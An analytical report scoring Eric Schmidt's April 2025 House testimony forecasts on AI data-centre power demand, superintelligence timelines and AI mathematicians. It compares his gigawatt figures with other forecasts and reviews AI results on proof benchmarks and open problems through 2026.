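# Eric Schmidt's April 2025 forecasts to Congress on AI power demand and AGI

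## What Schmidt told the committee and which claims can be scored

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. By 2025 he chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-partisan group he had founded in 2021 to strengthen America's position in AI. On 9 April 2025 he testified before the full Energy and Commerce Committee of the US House of Representatives. The hearing's official record is the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, had heard Schmidt present *Genesis*, his book with Henry Kissinger, at the Library of Congress and thought the rest of Congress should hear him too. Guthrie wanted both parties to agree on rules for AI and on a way to generate far more electricity for it, which he described as a race with China. Schmidt's forecasts supported that argument.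 He said AI would soon be very capable and would need enormous amounts of power, so the country should quickly build every kind of generation it could. He also told Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts that he had invested in Commonwealth Fusion, a fusion-power company in her district, and that he chaired a competitor on the West Coast. He said fusion would arrive too late for the demand he was describing, but his written statement asked for it to become a national priority, and a forecast of scarce power strengthens the case for that request.

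In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt (2025) made a longer and more cautious argument than he did in person. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level cognitive abilities and conceded that its exact arrival is hard to predict. All his dated forecasts about AI's abilities or its power demand come from his spoken testimony, either the five-minute opening statement or his answers to members. Spoken figures are easier to garble than written ones, and two of his need fixing before anyone can score them.

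### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and utilisation

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which something uses or supplies electricity. Schmidt equated one gigawatt with an average American nuclear power plant, which is about right for a single large reactor, though many plants have two or more. He said that people were planning single data centres of 10 GW. For comparison, Manish Bhatia, an executive at the memory-chip maker Micron, told the same hearing that a full-scale chip factory would draw about 0.4 GW, and Rep. August Pfluger put peak demand on the Texas grid at 80 to 85 GW.

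A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh.

Data centres do not draw their maximum power all the time. Utilisation is their average draw as a share of that maximum. At 60 percent utilisation, a one-gigawatt site averages 0.6 GW and uses about 5.3 TWh a year. Developers usually announce projects in gigawatts of maximum draw, while national statistics tend to count terawatt-hours, so the same forecast can look quite different depending on which of the two it is compared with. Schmidt's 29 GW by 2027 would be about 254 TWh a year at full use and about 152 TWh at 60 percent. He did not say whether he meant the maximum or the average.

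### The forecasts and their due dates

A forecast needs a due date, the day by which it must come true to count as correct. "By 2027" could mean before that year begins or before it ends, so the table uses the end of the year, which gives Schmidt more time. Where he gave a range of years, the due date is the far end of the range, counted from the hearing. The forecasts come from what he said at the hearing and the written statement he filed for it. The table leaves out the answers he sent to members afterwards, which begin on page 206 of the hearing record.

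| Forecast, in Schmidt's words | Where | Whose view | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mathematicians "as good as the top-level graduate students in math", "in the next year" | Opening statement | The industry's, including his own ("we are building") | 9 April 2026 |
| "an additional 29 gigawatts of power by 2027" | Opening statement | An estimate he thinks "most likely" | End of 2027 |
| "67 more gigawatts by 2030" | Opening statement | The same estimate | End of 2030 |
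| "90 gigawatts in the next 3 to 5 years", for the United States | Answer to Rep. Ocasio-Cortez | His own ("we are talking about") | 9 April 2030 |
| Human-level intelligence "within 3 to 4 years" | Opening statement | "Some people think" | 9 April 2029 |
| Superintelligence "could occur within a decade" | Opening statement | "We believe, as an industry" | 9 April 2035 |
| "an Einstein on their phone or in their pocket", for every American, in 5 to 10 years | Answer to Rep. Bentz | His own | 9 April 2035 |
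| The industry's share of generation goes "from 3 percent to 99 percent" | Opening statement | "Many people think" | None |
| AI programmers "will replace traditional software programmers" | Opening statement | His own | None |
| Systems that advance by "recursive self-learning" | Written statement | His own | None |
| Computation "requiring potentially 100x more energy" | Written statement | His own | None |

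Only the forecast about mathematicians had come due by December 2026. It is also one of the better ones to test, because it specifies both a comparison group and a date. But it doesn't specify the task. A top graduate student passes examinations, solves hard problems set by someone else, and eventually does research, and a system might match the student at one of these well before the others.

Schmidt attributed the forecast of human-level intelligence in three to four years to "some people" and did not adopt it. If no such system exists by the end of April 2029, their forecast will have been wrong, but his statement that they held that view will still be true. He did use the short timetable as part of his case for urgency, and a listener could easily have thought the forecast was his own.

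Schmidt's claim about superintelligence, which he defined as intelligence higher than that of humans, is closer to a forecast of his own, because he counted himself in the industry that believed it. But he said only that it "could" arrive by 2035. Its absence in 2035 would not strictly refute that, so a scorer has to read the claim as saying that superintelligence will probably arrive by then. When Guthrie questioned him, Schmidt was more certain that it would arrive but less specific about when, saying that everyone in the room would live to see it, which is too vague a deadline to score.

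Schmidt made the Einstein forecast in his own voice and said "will". It is hard to measure because there is no agreed test for the equivalent of an Einstein. Taken literally, it would also be false if even one American had no phone. The sensible reading is that anyone with an ordinary phone could consult a system of that calibre.

One of Schmidt's undated claims concerns programmers. He said the industry was developing AI programmers "very, very quickly", which describes the pace of development. He did not say when they would replace human programmers or how many they would replace.

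Schmidt wrote of "recursive self-learning," meaning systems that train on data they generate themselves and need only electricity to advance. He thought it was most likely in mathematics and programming, because a system can check a proof or improve code without running a physical experiment. Evidence can show whether this has happened or how close it is, but the claim can't be scored as late because it has no date. His claim of a hundredfold rise in energy is even vaguer. It lacks both a date and a starting point, and the word "potentially" weakens it considerably.

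Schmidt also warned that in five years China would be able to mount cyberattacks on American infrastructure that the United States could not defend against. He expected several companies to demonstrate fusion by roughly 2030, but he did not expect abundant fusion power until between 2040 and 2045, so he did not count on it to supply the gigawatts AI would need.

### Is it 67 gigawatts or 96?

The estimate Schmidt favoured has two parts, 29 GW by 2027 and "67 more gigawatts by 2030". If the second figure is added to the first, data centres would need 96 GW more by 2030 than they used in April 2025. If both figures are running totals from April 2025, they would need 67 GW more. The difference is 29 GW, or the output of 29 nuclear plants of the size Schmidt used for comparison.

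Schmidt's wording favours adding the two figures, because "more" comes straight after a figure he called "additional" and most naturally means on top of it. But he was reading out numbers quickly, and he named no source for the estimate that could settle the question.

Better evidence came later in the hearing, when Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York asked Schmidt to repeat what he had said about scale. He told her that the country had roughly 90 nuclear plants and would need 90 GW in the next three to five years. She asked whether that was for AI data centres, and he replied that it was for the United States. His figure is much closer to 96 GW, the sum of 29 and 67, than to 67 GW. The dates also agree, since five years from the hearing is April 2030. His reply also clarifies the opening statement, which didn't say whether the 29 and 67 GW were for American data centres or the world's.

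Schmidt called the 90 GW "insane, in terms of a build", which suggests he meant an addition, since a build does not include what already exists. But he could have been giving Ocasio-Cortez the total, which would fit the lower figure of 67 GW. American data centres already drew about 20 GW on average, and adding 67 makes 87, which also rounds to 90. He may also have chosen 90 because it matched the number of nuclear plants he had just mentioned, in which case the figure is less precise than it looks and gives weaker support for 96.

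So 96 GW is the better reading, though not a certain one. The choice of reading affects whether the forecast succeeds only if additions by 2030 are at least 67 GW but less than 96 GW.

The forecast is also hard to score because Schmidt said data centres "will require" this power, which is a claim about need. He was asking Congress to help meet that need because he feared the country would not. If shortages of generation or grid connections hold back construction, the amount built could fall well short of the forecast, yet the forecast of need could still be defended. Unmet need is very hard to observe, but what developers build and how much power their data centres draw can both be measured. A fair score has to rest on those measurements while allowing for projects that stalled only because they could not get power.

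### The "99 percent" figure

Just before the gigawatt estimate, Schmidt told the committee that many people expected his industry's share of total electricity generation to go from 3 percent to 99 percent. TechBriefly's *AI could consume 99% electricity, ex-Google CEO warns* (2025), published five days after the hearing, changed the figure to 99 percent of the world's electricity. Wilkins wrote in *Power Hungry*, an article for the website Futurism, that Schmidt had told Congress 99 percent of electricity would "soon" go to AI. Schmidt had attributed the figure to other people, and he had not given a date or mentioned the world.

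He almost certainly meant 9. His own gigawatts rule out anything near 99, as a short sum shows. American power stations generate about 4,300 TWh a year, an average of roughly 490 GW. David Turk, a former deputy secretary of energy who testified alongside Schmidt, said data centres used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, which works out at a little over 20 GW. Take 20 GW as the starting point, add all 96 GW, let them run flat out all year, and assume that no other use of electricity grows:

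(20 + 96) ÷ (490 + 96) = 116 ÷ 586 ≈ 20 percent

Each of those assumptions raises the share. If the new data centres run at 60 percent utilisation, the share is about 14 percent. With 67 GW instead of 96 GW, at full utilisation, it is about 16 percent.

Homes, factories and everything else that is not a data centre now use about 470 GW on average. If that use stayed the same, data centres would have to draw some 46,500 GW to reach 99 percent of the total, nearly 500 times the increase Schmidt forecast. If total generation stayed the same instead, all other uses would have to share about 5 GW.

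Numbers from the hearing allow a rougher check. Bhatia cited an estimate that total American power demand could rise by 128 GW in five years, which he said was an increase of more than 15 percent. By the same ratio, 96 GW would be an increase of between 11 and 12 percent.

The 9 percent figure, by contrast, did come up at the hearing. Rep. Rick Allen of Georgia, questioning Schmidt, said that data centres could consume upwards of 9 percent of US electricity by about 2030, and Schmidt did not dispute it in his answer. Turk quoted a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast of 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028, a range with a midpoint close to 9. Schmidt's own figure for 2027 gives a similar share. Adding 29 GW at full use to the existing 20 GW makes 49 GW out of 519 GW, or 9.4 percent. His 96 GW for 2030 would exceed 9 percent, so the percentage and the gigawatts probably came from different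 estimates.

Schmidt wrote of computation that could need a hundred times more energy, but this does not support the larger number. A hundred times 20 GW is 2,000 GW, about four times what the whole country generates now, and would bring the data-centre share only to about 81 percent if other uses held steady. Schmidt also did not apply the multiple to data centres as a group or give a year for it. If he had expected it by 2030, he would not have called 96 GW the most likely estimate.

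The 99 percent figure is more likely to be Schmidt's slip of the tongue than a stenographer's error, because TechBriefly reported it in April, months before the official record of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce was certified on 6 October 2025. Either way, the correction to 9 is an inference. Schmidt did not take the figure back during the hearing, no member challenged it, and the record still has 99. He attributed the figure to "many people" and set no date, so neither version can be scored as his forecast, though the gigawatt figures can be.

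## How the power forecast compares with what has been built

Schmidt told Ocasio-Cortez that he expected so much new power demand because AI companies were moving to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. The ChatGPT that most people knew took in language and gave language back. Companies were training the reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and the training software strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. Every attempt uses computation, and so does each step the finished model takes to answer a user.

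Rep. Robert Latta of Ohio, paraphrasing the head of the chip designer Nvidia, told the hearing that computation had risen a hundredfold. That may be the origin of the "100x more energy" in Schmidt's written statement. But energy use doesn't rise as fast as computation, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Reasoning models are a good reason to expect a steep rise in demand, but not a basis for forecasting any particular number of gigawatts.

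### The likely sources of his figures

Schmidt did not name a source for his figures of 29 and 67 GW. Goldman Sachs' *AI to drive 165% increase in data center power demand by 2030* (2025), published two months before the hearing, has the closest matching forecast. The bank's analysts estimated that the world's data centres were using about 55 GW, and expected 84 GW by 2027 and about 122 GW of capacity online by the end of 2030. Subtracting 55 from each forecast gives 29 and 67.

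Subtracting 55 GW from 122 GW gives 67 GW, exactly Schmidt's number, but 55 GW was power in use and 122 GW is capacity. Existing capacity was 59 GW, so the increase in capacity is 63 GW. Because Schmidt's number matches the incorrect result rather than the correct one, a coincidence is less likely.

If Goldman Sachs was the source, both of Schmidt's figures are increases from the same starting point. The total increase by 2030 would then be 67 GW worldwide, not the 96 GW his wording suggested.

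The 90 GW he gave Ocasio-Cortez probably came from a different source. The committee's hearing record includes *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (McGeady, Majkut and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The report uses data from the research firm SemiAnalysis to put American data centres at 32 GW in 2024 and 124 GW in 2030, a gain of 92 GW. Two days after the hearing, Schmidt told the TED conference in Vancouver about an estimate that American industry would need 90 additional gigawatts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada has answer to energy needs in AI race, ex-Google CEO says* (2025). So he meant the 90 GW as an addition. If the figure has a separate source, it no longer supports adding 29 to 67.

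The committee could not have known any of this. Schmidt gave the figures while asking for American power plants, so members would have assumed they were figures for the United States. Both versions of the forecast therefore need to be compared with what has been built.

### What others were forecasting

In *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony*, Turk called the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) forecast that data centres would use 6.7 to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028 the most rigorous estimate of their demand. Slocum (2025), testifying to another House panel eight days before the hearing, gave the same forecast as a rise from 176 TWh in 2023 to between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, which in average power is a rise from 20 GW to between 37 and 66 GW.

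McGeady and colleagues list Berkeley Lab's forecast as a rise from 20 GW to between 74 and 132 GW, which makes the growth look much faster than it is because the figures use different measures. The 20 GW is an average draw, while 74 and 132 GW are the maximum draws that correspond to 325 and 580 TWh a year at 50 percent utilisation.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the International Energy Agency (IEA) also made forecasts. The Atlantic Council's *To win the AI race, the US needs an all-of-the-above energy strategy* (2025) cites EPRI's highest case, and R&D World reported the IEA's projection. McGeady and colleagues collected the CSIS and RAND figures in the table.

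| Forecaster | Region and coverage | Starting level | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | US, all data centres | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 |
| EPRI, highest case | US, all data centres | About 4% of electricity in 2023 | About 9% by 2030 |
| CSIS | US, AI data centres only | 4 GW in 2024 | 84 GW by 2030 |
| SemiAnalysis | US, active and planned capacity | 32 GW in 2024 | 124 GW in 2030 |
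| Goldman Sachs | World, all data centres | 55 GW in early 2025 | 84 GW by 2027, 122 GW by end of 2030 |
| RAND | World, AI data centres only | 11 GW in 2024 | 68 GW by 2027, 327 GW by 2030 |
| IEA | World, all data centres | Annual electricity use | More than double by 2030 |

Schmidt's US figures of 67, 90 and 96 GW were high but within the range of other forecasts. Norris (2025), testifying to Congress in March, estimated that US demand would grow by up to 65 GW through 2029. The US Department of Energy later found that major projections of extra demand for 2030 ranged from about 35 to 108 GW, a range that the America First Policy Institute cites.

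Forecasts of data center power demand have been both too high and too low. Latitude Media's *Bad data means bad predictions, experts advise Congress on AI load growth* mentions estimates of more than 1,000 TWh worldwide by 2026. Actual use in 2025 was about 485 TWh, according to Enlit World's April 2026 article *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. In February 2026, EPRI raised its forecast of data centers' share of US generation by 2030 to between 9 and 17 percent. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, reported that EPRI's estimates were about 60 percent higher than two years earlier.

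### Choosing what to measure

How the forecast compares with what has been built depends heavily on whether the comparison uses chip load or whole-site load. Chip load is what the computing equipment draws, and whole-site load adds cooling and other overheads. One Goldman Sachs analyst put cooling at 35 to 40 percent of a big cloud company's energy use. At that share, 29 GW of whole-site load leaves about 18 GW for everything else. New sites usually use a smaller share for cooling.

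The size of a grid connection is the most power a utility has agreed to deliver. It can exceed what the site uses, and it excludes power from any generators the owner has installed. Announced capacity is what a developer says it will build. EPRI (2026) advises treating it as a sign of what is in the pipeline rather than as a forecast of near-term peak demand, partly because sites take time to reach full load.

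The best test of Schmidt's forecast is the whole-site load of data centres in operation, because he was talking about the power that data centres would require. Announced capacity includes centres that haven't been built and don't need power yet. By that measure he would already look right, since S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* refers to a pipeline of about 85 GW in requests for new American capacity by 2030, almost three times his 29 GW.

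### The pace towards 29 gigawatts

Scoring the forecast directly would require two counts of American data centres, made the same way in April 2025 and late 2026. The available substitutes are estimates of the starting level and forecasts of growth. Hering and Dlin (2025) reported that 451 Research, part of S&P Global, expected American data centres to need 22 percent more grid power at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives the same firm's forecast of energy use as 366 TWh in 2025 and 728 TWh by 2030, which implies growth of about 15 percent a year.

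The table applies those growth rates to different starting levels. It also covers the world, using the IEA's figures of 485 TWh for 2025 and 1,000 TWh for 2030. All the gains are calculated from forecasts.

| Starting level | Yearly growth | Gain, April 2025 to early December 2026 | Gain by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 32 GW of capacity at end of 2024 | 22% | 13 GW | 24 GW |
| US, 366 TWh in 2025 (42 GW average) | 15% | 10 GW | 18 GW |
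| US, 366 TWh in 2025 (42 GW average) | 22% | 16 GW | 29 GW |
| World, 485 TWh in 2025 (55 GW average) | 16% | 15 GW | 26 GW |

If "by 2027" means the end of that year, 605 of the forecast's 996 days had passed by 5 December 2026. An even pace would have added about 18 GW by then, and every estimate in the table is lower. If Schmidt meant the start of 2027, almost all of the 29 GW should already be running, and the forecast is on course to be clearly too high.

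An even pace is only a rough guide. An industry growing by a constant percentage adds more each year than the last, so it falls behind an even pace at first and catches up later. Growing this way from 34 GW to 63 GW over the forecast period would have added 15 to 16 GW by now, compared with 18 GW at an even pace. Large campuses also add capacity in blocks, so a few openings in one quarter can move the total by several gigawatts.

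The American version of the forecast is therefore probably behind schedule, but it could still come true by the end of 2027. Data centres would have to grow by about 25 percent a year from the lower starting level, or 22 percent from the higher one.

The higher starting level of 366 TWh is doubtful. It would be three quarters of the IEA's worldwide total, so the two organisations can't be counting the same things. 451 Research includes cryptocurrency mining, which may explain some of the gap. If the true American level is lower, the same percentage growth adds fewer gigawatts.

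The forecast is more likely to come true if it is read as worldwide. The IEA's 485 TWh averages 55 GW, the level from which Goldman Sachs started, and steady growth towards the IEA's 2030 figure would add 26 of the 29 GW by the end of 2027. A later Goldman Sachs paper, *How AI is transforming data centers and ramping up power demand*, forecasts a worldwide total of 92 GW by 2027 instead of the earlier 84 GW. It describes this as growth of about 50 percent, which implies a rise of about 31 GW from about 61 GW, close to the original 29 GW.

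### Checking the 2030 figures

Schmidt's figures for 2030 are easier to test against an energy forecast. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* projects that the world's data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's November 2026 article *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is about 515 TWh more than in 2025.

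| Addition by 2030 | Energy at full use | Energy at 60% utilisation | Share of the IEA's world increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 GW | 841 TWh | 505 TWh | 163% or 98% |
| 90 GW | 788 TWh | 473 TWh | 153% or 92% |
| 67 GW | 587 TWh | 352 TWh | 114% or 68% |

If the 96 GW is for the United States alone and runs at 60 percent utilisation, it would account for almost all of the worldwide increase the IEA projects, leaving about 10 TWh for all other countries combined. At full utilisation, it would far exceed that increase. The 90 GW figure is nearly as hard to reconcile with the IEA's projection, so if the IEA is roughly right, both American figures are much too high. The 67 GW figure is plausible as a worldwide total, and would match the IEA's increase at about 88 percent utilisation.

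The right utilisation rate to assume is in dispute. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* describes operators trying to run as close to full capacity as they can, day and night, while Berkeley Lab's figures imply 50 percent utilisation. McGeady and colleagues wrote that the data centres under development could use more than 800 TWh a year, which is possible only if all 92 GW of the planned increase runs at full capacity all year.

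Other recent forecasts make Schmidt's more plausible, but they don't make 90 or 96 GW likely. 451 Research forecasts that American data centres will use 362 TWh more electricity a year in 2030 than in 2025. At 60 percent utilisation, that would require about 69 GW of new capacity, enough to reach 67 GW in the United States alone. MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?* quotes a BloombergNEF forecast of 106 GW by 2035. That is 74 GW above the starting level of 32 GW, but five years later than Schmidt's date of 2030.

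The strongest argument for Schmidt's larger figures is that forecasters keep raising theirs. Goldman Sachs' *GS SUSTAIN* (2026) forecast that power demand from data centres would grow 220 percent between 2023 and 2030, up from an earlier forecast of 175 percent. If the baseline is still the 400 TWh the bank had earlier given for 2023, demand would reach about 1,280 TWh, well above the IEA's 1,000 TWh. If American data centres added 96 GW of capacity at 60 percent utilisation to the roughly 20 GW they already averaged, they would use about 14 percent of the country's electricity, which is within EPRI's new range and above the highest case in its old one.

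### Has anyone built a 10-gigawatt site?

No 10 GW data centre was running by December 2026. Schmidt had told the committee only that people were planning them. In his written statement he was more cautious, describing discussions of sites needing 1 to 5 GW, "even up to 10". He used 5 GW as the size of a large site when answering Rep. Paul Tonko of New York.

The projects with firmer dates were much smaller. An EPRI study covered by S&P Global projected a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, by 2026, as part of the Stargate project. It also noted that a separate 5 GW Stargate plan for 2030 might have been cancelled. McGeady and colleagues describe a 2 GW site Meta was developing in Louisiana, with gas plants to supply it. At the hearing, Rep. Troy Balderson of Ohio said that signed agreements would bring all the data centres in central Ohio, one of the country's largest clusters, to 5 GW by 2030.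 A single 10 GW site would need twice as much power.

### Need, supply and the queue for power

Schmidt could reasonably answer a low count by saying that he forecast need, not supply, because the supply problems were real. McGeady and colleagues reported waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia. Gas-turbine makers had orders stretching past 2028, so a plant using a turbine ordered in early 2025 was unlikely to open before 2030. Norris found that transformer delivery times had grown from under a year in 2020 to between two and five years.

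But the defence depends on how much demand went unmet, and connection queues are a poor measure of that. A developer may ask several utilities for power and build only one site, or reserve power for a project that never finds a customer. The five-year delays that Balderson described to the committee were also for power plants waiting to connect, so they show that new supply was slow to arrive, but not how much power data centre developers wanted.

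Companies' spending is more convincing evidence of need. McGeady and colleagues wrote that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had, so those companies needed more power. Elon Musk's company xAI rented portable gas generators for its Memphis data centre because the wait for grid power was too long, even though the generators cost far more to run. xAI met its need that way, so the site's load already counts as built. Crediting Schmidt with unmet need as well would require finding projects that had land, money and chips and were waiting only for electricity.

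A shortage of chips could prevent many of the requested projects from going ahead. London Economics International (2025) added up the load forecasts of American grid operators, estimated the electricity each AI chip would use, and compared the result with the world's supply of chips. It concluded that chipmakers could not supply enough to fill the projected data centres. The IEA's 2026 outlook also lists shortages of chip packaging and memory among the limits on growth, alongside slow grid connections and scarce power equipment. A chip shortage would not support Schmidt's defence the way a shortage of turbines or grid connections would, because a data centre without chips doesn't need the power.

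## Testing the forecasts about AI programmers and mathematicians

Schmidt expected AI to advance fastest in mathematics and programming, where it can check its work without physical experiments. A programmer can run a program seconds after writing it, while a biologist has to wait for an experiment to finish.

Quick checking matters because companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and each one has to be judged a success or a failure. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can go through a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, and reject any step that does not follow from the earlier ones. In programming, people write tests that the finished program has to pass. A model can therefore make millions of attempts without anyone having to read them.

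But passing a set of tests shows much less than passing a proof checker. If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem is true as written. Code can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried, or do something its users never wanted. Schmidt's argument is therefore stronger for mathematics than for programming. It is limited even in mathematics, because mathematicians normally write proofs in ordinary language, and human experts had to grade many of the results that bear on his forecast.

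### Did AI match top graduate students by April 2026?

Whether the forecast about mathematicians came true depends on which of a student's tasks counts: passing examinations, proving lemmas (smaller results needed for a larger one) that a supervisor assigns, or choosing and solving a research problem. By the due date, 9 April 2026, AI could pass hard examinations, and the best systems could prove about half the lemmas in a difficult test, but nobody had shown that AI could choose a good research problem.

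The best-known examination result came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, and the Olympiad certified its result. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every frontier model had reached gold.

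Olympiad problems require ingenuity but little advanced knowledge, so they do not much resemble a doctoral student's examinations. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days, is a better test of knowledge. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had solved about 40 percent of the problems in the easiest three of FrontierMath's four tiers. Few students could do that across so many fields. However, OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to some of the problems and solutions.

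*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), published two months before Schmidt's deadline, is a good test of whether AI can prove lemmas it is assigned. It poses ten questions from the mathematicians' own research, which they had already answered with proofs of about five pages or less. They kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions. The proofs had never appeared online, so a model could not simply look them up.

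The best public models struggled with many of the questions when they had only one attempt. The companies' internal systems did better. OpenAI judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its model's ten proofs were probably correct. It had also counted a sixth until experts persuaded it otherwise. According to Liu, a majority of assessors accepted each of six proofs by Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia.

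OpenAI's model had some human help. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it for clearer versions of proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. Graduate students also get hints from their supervisors, so the hints don't make the comparison unfair. Picking the best attempt is more of a problem, because a student has to know which of their own proofs is right.

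A top student probably would not have done as well across all ten questions, which ranged from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra. OpenAI thought that a department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of them in a week. A student working in the right field might well have solved the one question in that field, with fewer false claims along the way. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated that a typical mathematician might create and answer a few such questions a year, so answering five or six in about a week is very fast.

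Four days after the due date, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described First Proof as arguably the moment AI models "finished graduate school". In March, an interviewee in The World's *AI is rapidly changing math* (2026) was a little more cautious, offering the rule of thumb that AI could do what a world expert in an area would find easy.

Evidence also came from unsolved problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than a thousand of them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of them to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid but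 not that it is new, and within hours of their first apparent success, on Problem 333, another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. By 4 January they had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one.

Google DeepMind tried its system on 700 of the problems that Bloom had marked as open, and it found solutions to 13. Quanta Magazine counts four of the solutions as new and nine as old ones that mathematicians had forgotten, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five as new and eight as old. By either count, the system found new solutions to fewer than 1% of the problems. A top student would not solve many of the 700 either, so the low rate doesn't show that AI was worse than a student. But a list of successes can be very misleading when it leaves out the failures. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine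 that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

There was much less evidence that AI could choose a problem. Aletheia had produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. But *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a system that generates, checks and corrects solutions to a research problem, and none of those steps involves choosing the problem. Mathematicians used DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which writes and improves programs, to study ways of ordering a set of objects. It produced code that pointed to high-dimensional cubes they had not been looking for, but the mathematicians recognised the cubes and saw that they mattered. People also chose the problem described in Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, a conjecture from a 2019 paper that one of its authors, Will Brian, had tried several times to prove.

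Schmidt's forecast is best scored as narrowly correct. Proving theorems is the most natural way to compare an AI system with a student, and supervisors often suggest their students' first research problems anyway. His phrase "we are building" also covers systems that companies had not released. The forecast would have failed if it had required a public product as reliable as a good student, or one that could find its own research topic.

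### How far AI went past the forecast

The public models took a little longer. In late April, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave several of them 30 minutes on each of ten new problems, and the models solved none (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). About a month later the organisers tested four systems with a 24-hour limit. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American. The cheapest, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, cost $117 for the whole set.

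The contributors to this second batch had estimated in advance how hard their problems were. Richard Schwartz of Brown University thought a good graduate student who knew his earlier work on paper Möbius bands could solve his problem fairly quickly. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting that earlier work, two of them without citing it. On another problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem.

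After that the comparison with students became much less useful. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, without hesitation. In October *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Computer scientists had assumed that the time needed for these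 problems must grow roughly as the square and the cube of their size, respectively. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995, which would hardly speed up any real program, but many other results depended on the assumption that no such improvement was possible.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, released with a short explanatory note. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed a day later. Volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed that it proved the right statement, and run the proof through several independent checkers. This very strongly supports Schmidt's argument about checkability, because nobody could have refereed 17 million lines by hand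 in a day.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not just disproving false conjectures.

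Many leading mathematicians accept all this but still object to the comparison. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They agreed that AI could solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

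The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example of what worried them. It would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines to a page, and a reader could accept every line without learning why the hypothesis is true. But some AI proofs have helped people understand more. After the unit-distance result, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture.

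The score for proving lemmas stands despite the medallists' objection, which matters more for the part of a student's training that nobody has tested. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Until someone has one, whether AI can choose and frame problems as well as a top student will be a matter of opinion.

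### Can AI do a programmer's job?

Schmidt told the committee that AI programmers "will replace traditional software programmers". Programmers can keep their jobs even if AI writes most code and can finish whole software tasks, although people often cite these as evidence for claims like his.

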